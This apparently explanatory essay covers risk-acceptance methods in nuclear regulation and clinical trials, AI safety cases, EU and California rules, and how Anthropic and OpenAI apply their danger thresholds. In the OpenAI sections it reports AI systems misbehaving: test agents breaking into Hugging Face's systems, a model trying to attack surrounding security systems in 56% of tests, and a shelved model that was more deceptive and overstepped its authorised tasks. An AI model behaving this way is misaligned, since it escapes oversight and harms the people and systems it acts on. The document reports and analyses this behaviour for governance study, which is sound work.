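Besides passing these comparisons, the change must comply with existing regulations and preserve *defence in depth*, several layers of protection in case one fails. A plant needs a robust design, ways to prevent core damage, a structure to contain radioactive material, and plans to protect people nearby. The NRC values these layers partly because they can help with failures that nobody foresaw and that the estimate therefore omits. In the example, reviewers might ask whether one crew services both pumps on the same day, since one mistake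 could then disable both.

The owner must also keep enough *safety margin*, the gap between what equipment can withstand and what engineers expect it to face. Finally, the owner must monitor the effects of the change. NRC staff should be satisfied that the monitoring measures represent the risk and would reveal a decline long before it threatened public health.

The NRC describes its numerical boundaries as "indicative" and deliberately blurry, and it examines a request more closely as the result approaches a boundary. An owner whose result is slightly too high may argue that the estimate leaves out some of the benefits, but must also look for harms it leaves out, such as extra work for the plant's operators. The NRC also considers the cumulative effect of changes. Ten changes like the one to the pumps would add 30 to the estimate, an increase that would be unacceptable in a single request.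 The city could similarly add up the decisions altered by a supplier's successive updates.

The limits are much firmer where owners may approve their own changes. If a result exceeds the guidelines, the owner can't declare it acceptable and has to ask the NRC. This is sensible because an independent regulator can be trusted with discretion more safely than the company that benefits. It suggests that AI companies should also have firm limits on what they can approve themselves.

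The comparison with AI fails in other ways. The NRC's method is for modest changes to reactors whose behaviour engineers know well, while a developer's next model may have abilities that no earlier model had. AI has no equivalent of core damage, which is an accepted measure of danger at every plant. Layers of protection may also be less independent in AI. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may miss the same problem.

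### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

Medical researchers sometimes have to decide whether to stop a trial early. If a new drug is killing patients, they should stop at once, but an early difference in deaths between the groups may be due to chance. Large trials often have a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians to advise on this decision.

Before the trial starts, the researchers and the committee agree on the main outcome, the dates of the interim analyses and how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial early. During the trial, the committee sees the results for each group, which are hidden from the researchers treating patients. At each analysis, it compares the difference between the groups with the agreed threshold for stopping. It also considers side effects, the quality of the data and new findings from other trials. It then recommends that the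 sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

The boundary has to allow for repeated testing. If a drug has no effect and statisticians test for a difference five times at the usual 5% standard, they have about a 14% chance of finding one. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that requires very strong evidence early on. With five equally spaced analyses, the first must show a difference that would arise by chance about once in 200,000 trials, while the last can use a standard of about 4%.

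A committee may depart from the boundary if it has good reasons. In the CHARM trial of candesartan, a drug for heart failure, early results crossed the boundary for benefit, but the committee recommended continuing. By the end, 23% of patients on candesartan and 25% of those on a placebo had died, a much less certain benefit than the early results had suggested. If the trial had stopped automatically at the boundary, doctors would have overestimated the drug's effect.

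Committees also need to track the harm itself, not just a proxy. After a heart attack, doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. In a trial of two such drugs that was stopped early, in 1989, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

A city could use much of this procedure. It could randomly assign half of its applications to an updated fraud model for three months and have an outside committee compare missed rent payments in the two groups. The procedure fits a powerful general-purpose model less well, because a company that releases one to everybody has no control group. Stopping a trial also protects the remaining patients, but a company can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

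### Safety cases

Before a release or a training run, a developer needs a way to combine very different kinds of evidence. One method is a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already write safety cases in other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments both to encourage AI companies to write them and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

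Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that designers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, which usually takes in the parts they control. They also specify the conditions in which people will use it. A tax office might put its chatbot, the log-in page and its security staff inside the boundary, and taxpayers' own phones outside. Its case that the chatbot won't disclose data to strangers could then rest on three claims:

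| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can read only the record of the person who has logged in | Access settings, and 200 hours of attempted break-ins | An update that gives it wider access |
| The log-in page admits the wrong person at most once in 100,000 visits | Three years of log-in records | A new method of stealing passwords |
| Staff end any improper access within a day | Twelve surprise drills | Cuts to the security team |

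At ten million visits a year, the log-in claim allows 100 disclosures. This number supports one part of the case, but the office also has to argue that 100 disclosures a year are acceptable and that the claims cover every important way data could leak. A reviewer might point out that employees can read the chatbot's transcripts, which none of the claims covers. If the three claims are independent, a reviewer who is 90% sure of each should be only 73% sure that all three are true.

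*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the claim that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. A developer lists the ways the model could help attackers, chooses test tasks to represent them, and shows that the model fails. To get from these numerical scores to the main claim, the developer has to argue that a model that fails the tasks couldn't help a real attacker. That argument doesn't hold if the testers didn't try hard enough to get the model to succeed.

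Long argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. One practical difficulty is that assurance usually concerns intended use under stated conditions. The tax office can describe both, but users, including attackers, find new purposes for a general-purpose model every day.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed using such arguments before a model is finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation to continue. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

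The documentation should cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour and how the company confines and monitors the model. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

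Letting any one reviewer veto a decision makes the process more cautious than a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, independently. At least one will spot it 94% of the time, but a majority will do so only 65% of the time. If each also wrongly objects to one sound case in ten, a veto blocks 27% of sound cases and a majority vote blocks 3%. Blocking more sound cases is reasonable if a delay does far less harm than a dangerous run. But the reviewers all work for the same company and read the same documents, so they may well miss the same flaw.

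Metrics are used again once training starts. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. This requirement is stricter than OpenAI's August rule, under which the company "expects" a pause, but the requirement covers only alerts that nobody answers. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the safety case. Auditors should have enough access to check the case, and the company should publish its findings after serious incidents. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice.

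Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against letting safety cases determine how fast AI companies proceed. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under great pressure to approve. Companies would then probably carry on dangerously with a "stamp of approval". Blocking only dangerous releases would also come too late if someone could steal the model before its release. Westover would rather start with blunt limits, such as a six-month wait before companies can use new models for AI research.

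OpenAI's guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, because they apply during training. They don't address the lack of a mature science of risk assessment. A developer whose safety case is weak for this reason should treat that as a reason to wait, but may not if it reviews its own case. Westover's limits would avoid that problem, though they could also delay a safe model. Westover concedes that a long pause might let an adversary build powerful AI first.

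Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that outside reviewers can't currently confirm that the model a company tested is the one people are using, or that the test transcripts are complete. With some other software, anyone can rebuild the program from its published code and check that the result is identical to the released version. Without an equivalent for AI, a well-argued safety case may describe a different model from the one the company released.

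### What Europe and California require

The EU and California both make AI companies explain their decisions about severe risks, but neither sets a numerical level of acceptable risk. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The main duties in California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

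| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53, as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates | The probability and severity of each risk, in numbers or words | Published summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, in no set format |
| Acceptance criteria | Measurable tiers chosen by the company, with a safety margin | Thresholds chosen by the company |
| Written reasons | A detailed justification for the EU's AI Office | A published safety framework, and a report with each new model |
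| If the risk is too high | The company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk | The company must follow its own framework |

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, companies use both triggers and full reviews. They run quick tests at points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of computing power, and investigate further if the results are worrying. They must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. An estimate can be a range of probabilities and euros or a single word such as "moderate".

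The company must define its risk tiers mainly by what a model can do and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The safety margin should allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. In its report to the AI Office, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable, how it made the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons. If one of those conditions occurs, it must update the report. This requirement is particularly useful because officials can check later whether the company noticed.

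*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to verify what the companies disclose. Officials still have to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies to cover. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives companies some reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to keep the commitments in them vague.

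On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published one document to satisfy both systems, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers risks such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The framework describes its tiers for cyberattacks as measurable, but the middle tier refers to a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Test scores help determine whether a model has reached a tier, and OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This cautious default matters more than the description of the tiers as measurable, because honest reviewers could easily disagree about what counts as substantial.

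### Choices to make before the evidence arrives

Whatever the design, decision-makers should write down their criteria before they see the results. The city's panel might agree to end the fraud system if more than one payment hold in a hundred leads to an eviction. Members can still depart from that criterion if circumstances change, as a clinical trial's monitoring committee can, but they should have to explain why.

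They also need a default for when the evidence is unclear, which should usually be the option that is easier to correct. A company that waits can still release a model next month, but it can't retrieve one that people have downloaded. In Irene's case, this would mean continuing to pay her during the investigation, because the city can try to recover money more easily than she can recover a lost home. But waiting can be the riskier choice. If a hospital delays a tool that detects cancer, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived.

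The reviewer should not depend on the project's success. Under the EU Code, a large company can meet its duty to assign responsibilities partly by putting risk monitoring under an executive who isn't also in charge of research or products. That executive still works for the company, so an outside reviewer is better for the most serious decisions, provided someone has the power to act on what the reviewer finds.

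Reviewers should record their disagreements and the reasons for them. An official learns less from hearing that five reviewers approved a system than from hearing that four approved it and the only security specialist objected. But people have to feel safe enough to object. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni call the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts, under clear procedures, "an essential safety mechanism". OpenAI had just dismissed all three, including Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its policies on sensitive information, and denies that safety concerns were the reason.

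Finally, the organisation has to compare past decisions with what happened. This is hardest when it rejected a system, because nobody sees the harm that system would have done. The city could run rejected updates in the background, without acting on their scores, and have its review officer read the files they would have selected. Even if nine in ten of these updates turned out to be harmless, rejecting them all would have been worthwhile if installing a faulty update was more than nine times as bad as rejecting a harmless one.

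## How AI developers have judged their own danger thresholds

AI companies started writing down their own danger thresholds in 2023, when no model came close to reaching them. By 2026 some models came close, and in most cases the companies themselves decided whether the thresholds had been reached.

### Thresholds in words, tests in numbers

A capability threshold describes something a model could do, or help someone do, that would call for stronger safeguards. Companies write the description before they have a model that fits it. They then run evaluations, which yield numbers, and decide whether the numbers mean that the description now fits. The wording in these examples comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

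| Threshold | What a test can measure | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons (Anthropic) | How many novices complete laboratory tasks with and without AI | How much help is significant |
| A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems without human help (OpenAI) | How many flaws it exploits in a test | How many systems count as many |
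| AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research (Anthropic) | How fast models' scores rise | How much of the rise is due to AI |

Even if a more accurate trial proved that AI makes novices exactly 1.4 times as likely to succeed, someone would still have to decide whether that increase is "significant".

The answer also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures how much a model helps people with biological weapons compared with the tools they had in 2021. Suppose 2% of novices would have succeeded at a task with the 2021 tools, 6% would succeed with everything already available today, and 8% would succeed with a new model. The success rate with the new model is four times the 2021 rate but only a third higher than today's.

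### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model passed a certain level of ability. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

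| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | If-then commitments |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A written case replaces tests specified in advance |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic drops the implied promise to pause and adds regular Risk Reports |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's outside trustees can demand an external review |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for automated research |

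Anthropic's rules for judging whether a model had crossed a danger threshold became less exact over time. In 2023, for example, a model would cross a threshold for autonomy if it passed at least half of a set of tasks. A year later, Anthropic instead required its staff to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

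Version 3.0 changed the "then" part of the policy's if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026) judged that the policy had succeeded in some ways. It had led the company to build better filters against questions about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also judged that governments had moved slowly and that the higher levels required protection that one company could not provide. For example, it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

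The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse. Stronger security against theft by states is now a recommendation for the industry. The company's main argument is that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

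Anthropic has also struggled to define its threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to progress as much in one year as it normally would in two. But if AI tools doubled what researchers achieve while a chip shortage halved it, models would improve at the usual rate, even though they would improve half as fast without AI. Since July, Anthropic has said that this wouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. That is reasonable for this purpose, but a company in this situation would already depend heavily on AI for its research.

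Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and its riskiest internal ones. Each report explains how the models could cause a catastrophe, what the safeguards achieve and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

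In February, Anthropic (2026) said that its risk reports would "quantify risk". However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades its main claims in words, so they are semi-quantitative at best. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment, a lasting tendency to pursue aims the developers did not intend, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

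Four modest arguments against hidden misalignment can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. If each argument alone would lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to 25%, four independent arguments would lower it to about 1%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that a misaligned model's behavior would eventually reveal the misalignment, the probability stays near 25%.

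Anthropic's specialists draft the report and their colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve it too.

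An outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic's redactions to the public version remove information a reader would need. The trust can also request one. The first condition may already apply. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a claim that Anthropic's stock market filing now says the company "has met" its threshold for accelerated AI development. This evidence is second-hand and comes from an article written by AI, so it is worth checking against the filing.

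### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", most clearly in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not prove that the risk is high, because a model that can answer written questions about laboratory work may be little use to a beginner doing that work.

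Suppose 95% of dangerous models would pass a quick test, and so would 60% of harmless ones. Assessors who start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous can lower that to 3% if the model fails. If it passes, the chance rises only to 28%. A test like this was useful while models failed it, but assessors learn little from it now that models pass.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, starting in May 2025. That protects against its own mistakes, but it didn't achieve another aim of the policy, which was to give the company evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act once a threshold was crossed. Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty weakens its public case.

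The threshold for novel weapons is higher. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in a commentary on the release, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

### A laboratory trial overtaken by new models

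*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether AI helps beginners. This was the trial of virus-related laboratory work in which novices did worse than forecasters had expected. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 of the 153 novices access to leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Nobody taught the novices the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

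Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

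Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

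The researchers also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. Still, they suggest that counting completed steps can reveal help that counting finished projects misses.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group became less convinced during the trial that the models were helping. Two in five people in that group never uploaded a picture to the models. More practised users might have got more out of the same models.

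The models tested were out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. The trial had started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and Anthropic had since released Opus 4.6. On 24 February, Anthropic said in explaining its new policy that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial but that the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

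The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Recruiting and supervising four times as many people would probably have taken longer, so the result would have been more precise, but the models tested would have been even older by the time the trial finished. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the newest models could do.

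### Asking the staff

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer rule it out. According to the system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a model, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

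Anthropic's researchers know the job better than any outsider, and no standard test covers all of it. But there were only 16 of them, and even if they were a random sample, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed. The range of productivity estimates suggests that they had very different experiences of the model or answered the question differently. Their employer would also have had to meet extra requirements if they had said yes.

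Anthropic acknowledged on 10 February that ruling out that Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. This was sensible, because the report did not depend on the survey being right.

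Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic kept only the higher of its two research thresholds. It dropped its promise that, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would make the case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The ability to replace a junior researcher may have been a poor marker of danger, and Anthropic may have been right to drop it. But the company did so just as it was becoming hard to deny that a model had crossed the threshold, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the timing was a coincidence.

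### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a dangerous new route. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

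The process combines the triggers and panels described earlier. Before a release, staff run automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a given capability level. Experts can then carry out a "deep dive", which may include attacking the system, consulting outside specialists or running laboratory studies. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), experts also use the deep dives to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

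The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders from different departments. The group can find that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold, or ask for a more in-depth investigation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision.

If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model without a deep dive. The group could therefore clear a model because testers failed to draw out its full capabilities. OpenAI recognises this problem and treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. The group can also request a deep dive regardless of the scores.

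### The Astra decisions

OpenAI had to use the Critical level for the first time in August 2026, for a model called Astra.

| Date | OpenAI's conclusion | Numerical evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks | Early test results | Experts' assessments, and the decision to act on a possibility |
| 1 September | Astra is at the Critical level | Benchmark scores | Experts' findings about well-protected software |
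| 1 September | The safeguards are good enough for release | Rates of refusal and of unauthorised behaviour | Whether the remaining risk is small enough |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its Astra model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It tightened security around Astra, began monitoring the model's reasoning for dangerous actions, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* cites a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

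On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to exploit known software flaws, but the score was hard to interpret because those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The test was not designed to look for such flaws, but finding and using them was closer to the wording of the threshold than any score.

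Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The threshold refers to "many" such systems, or to planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction, so someone had to judge that success against two products was enough. OpenAI interpreted its wording strictly, although a looser interpretation would have let it move faster.

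OpenAI's next steps are harder to assess. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. This may have complied with the framework, if the stricter controls count as specifying those safeguards. But OpenAI wrote both the framework and the controls, and it was also OpenAI that judged the controls sufficient.

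The case for releasing Astra also combined numbers with judgement. In tests where users tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one worked. OpenAI has other defences, such as software that scans conversations and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, so the true risk should be lower, but the refusal rate alone isn't enough to judge whether it is low enough.

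OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was extremely hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of tests. By the rule of three, 50 tests without an attempt would still allow a true rate of up to 6%, and 1,000 would allow up to 0.3%. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit access to its advanced cyber abilities at first to a small group of testers.

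On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The concern this time was the model's behaviour, which a threshold for dangerous abilities might not cover. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

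### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria to compare the published policies of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without solving open scientific problems.

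All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the greatest risk they are willing to accept. A full definition would give both a severity and a probability. OpenAI's framework gives the severity in deaths and dollars, but instead of a probability it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One executive might take that to allow a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year and another a 1 in 100,000 chance, and both could sincerely say they were following the framework.

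The scores are based on judgements. The researchers graded each criterion from 0% ("not mentioned at all") to 100%, chose weights and averaged the results. Because the grades are ordinal, the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is meaningless, but the gap between either of them and Cohere would probably remain under any reasonable change of scale. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 grades, so readers can check them.

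Researchers at SaferAI graded companies on their written policies, and a company may do better or worse in practice. They assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before version 3.0. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

### Flexible or rigid criteria

Critics of flexible criteria object that the people applying them want a particular answer. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, one critic complained that two executives would now judge whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one of them, the chief executive, had a strong incentive to release it. Others replied that the 2023 policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only approve or reject a case made by their staff. The reply is partly right, but the conflict of interest remains because the staff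 work for the same company.

Rigid criteria give a company a strong reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so means an automatic pause. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 of its policy. They were initially rather negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it would not follow in practice. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause for when competitors did not match Anthropic's safeguards.

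The two arguments are compatible. A company that cares only about money will declare a threshold crossed if:

cost of the required response < probability of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a company that declares its model has crossed a danger threshold must respond with a pause that costs $1 billion, while hiding the crossing would cost $5 billion if it came out. With a 10% chance of exposure, silence costs $500 million on average, which is less than the pause, so the company stays silent. It would declare the crossing if the required response were extra monitoring that cost $100 million. It would also declare if the response were still the pause but outside assessors raised the chance of exposure to 50%, because silence would then cost $2.5 billion on average.

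Without the pause commitment, Anthropic has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, but the admission is also less useful. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk while justifying a release won't provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Making dishonesty more likely to be exposed avoids this trade-off, but they find the new policy weak in this respect because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

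On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its newest model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The model's filters against misuse had not reached "the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei said the delay could be extended in January if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic has also given outsiders more access to its models, bringing in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access".

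Both companies have therefore held back models to their own disadvantage, and Anthropic did so nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. This is evidence against the view that a company will always interpret a flexible standard in its own favour. But the public hears about a threshold mainly when a company announces that a model has reached it or might have. If staff looked at borderline results and decided to say nothing, the public would probably not know. Evaluators inside the companies could find and report such cases if they were free to publish.
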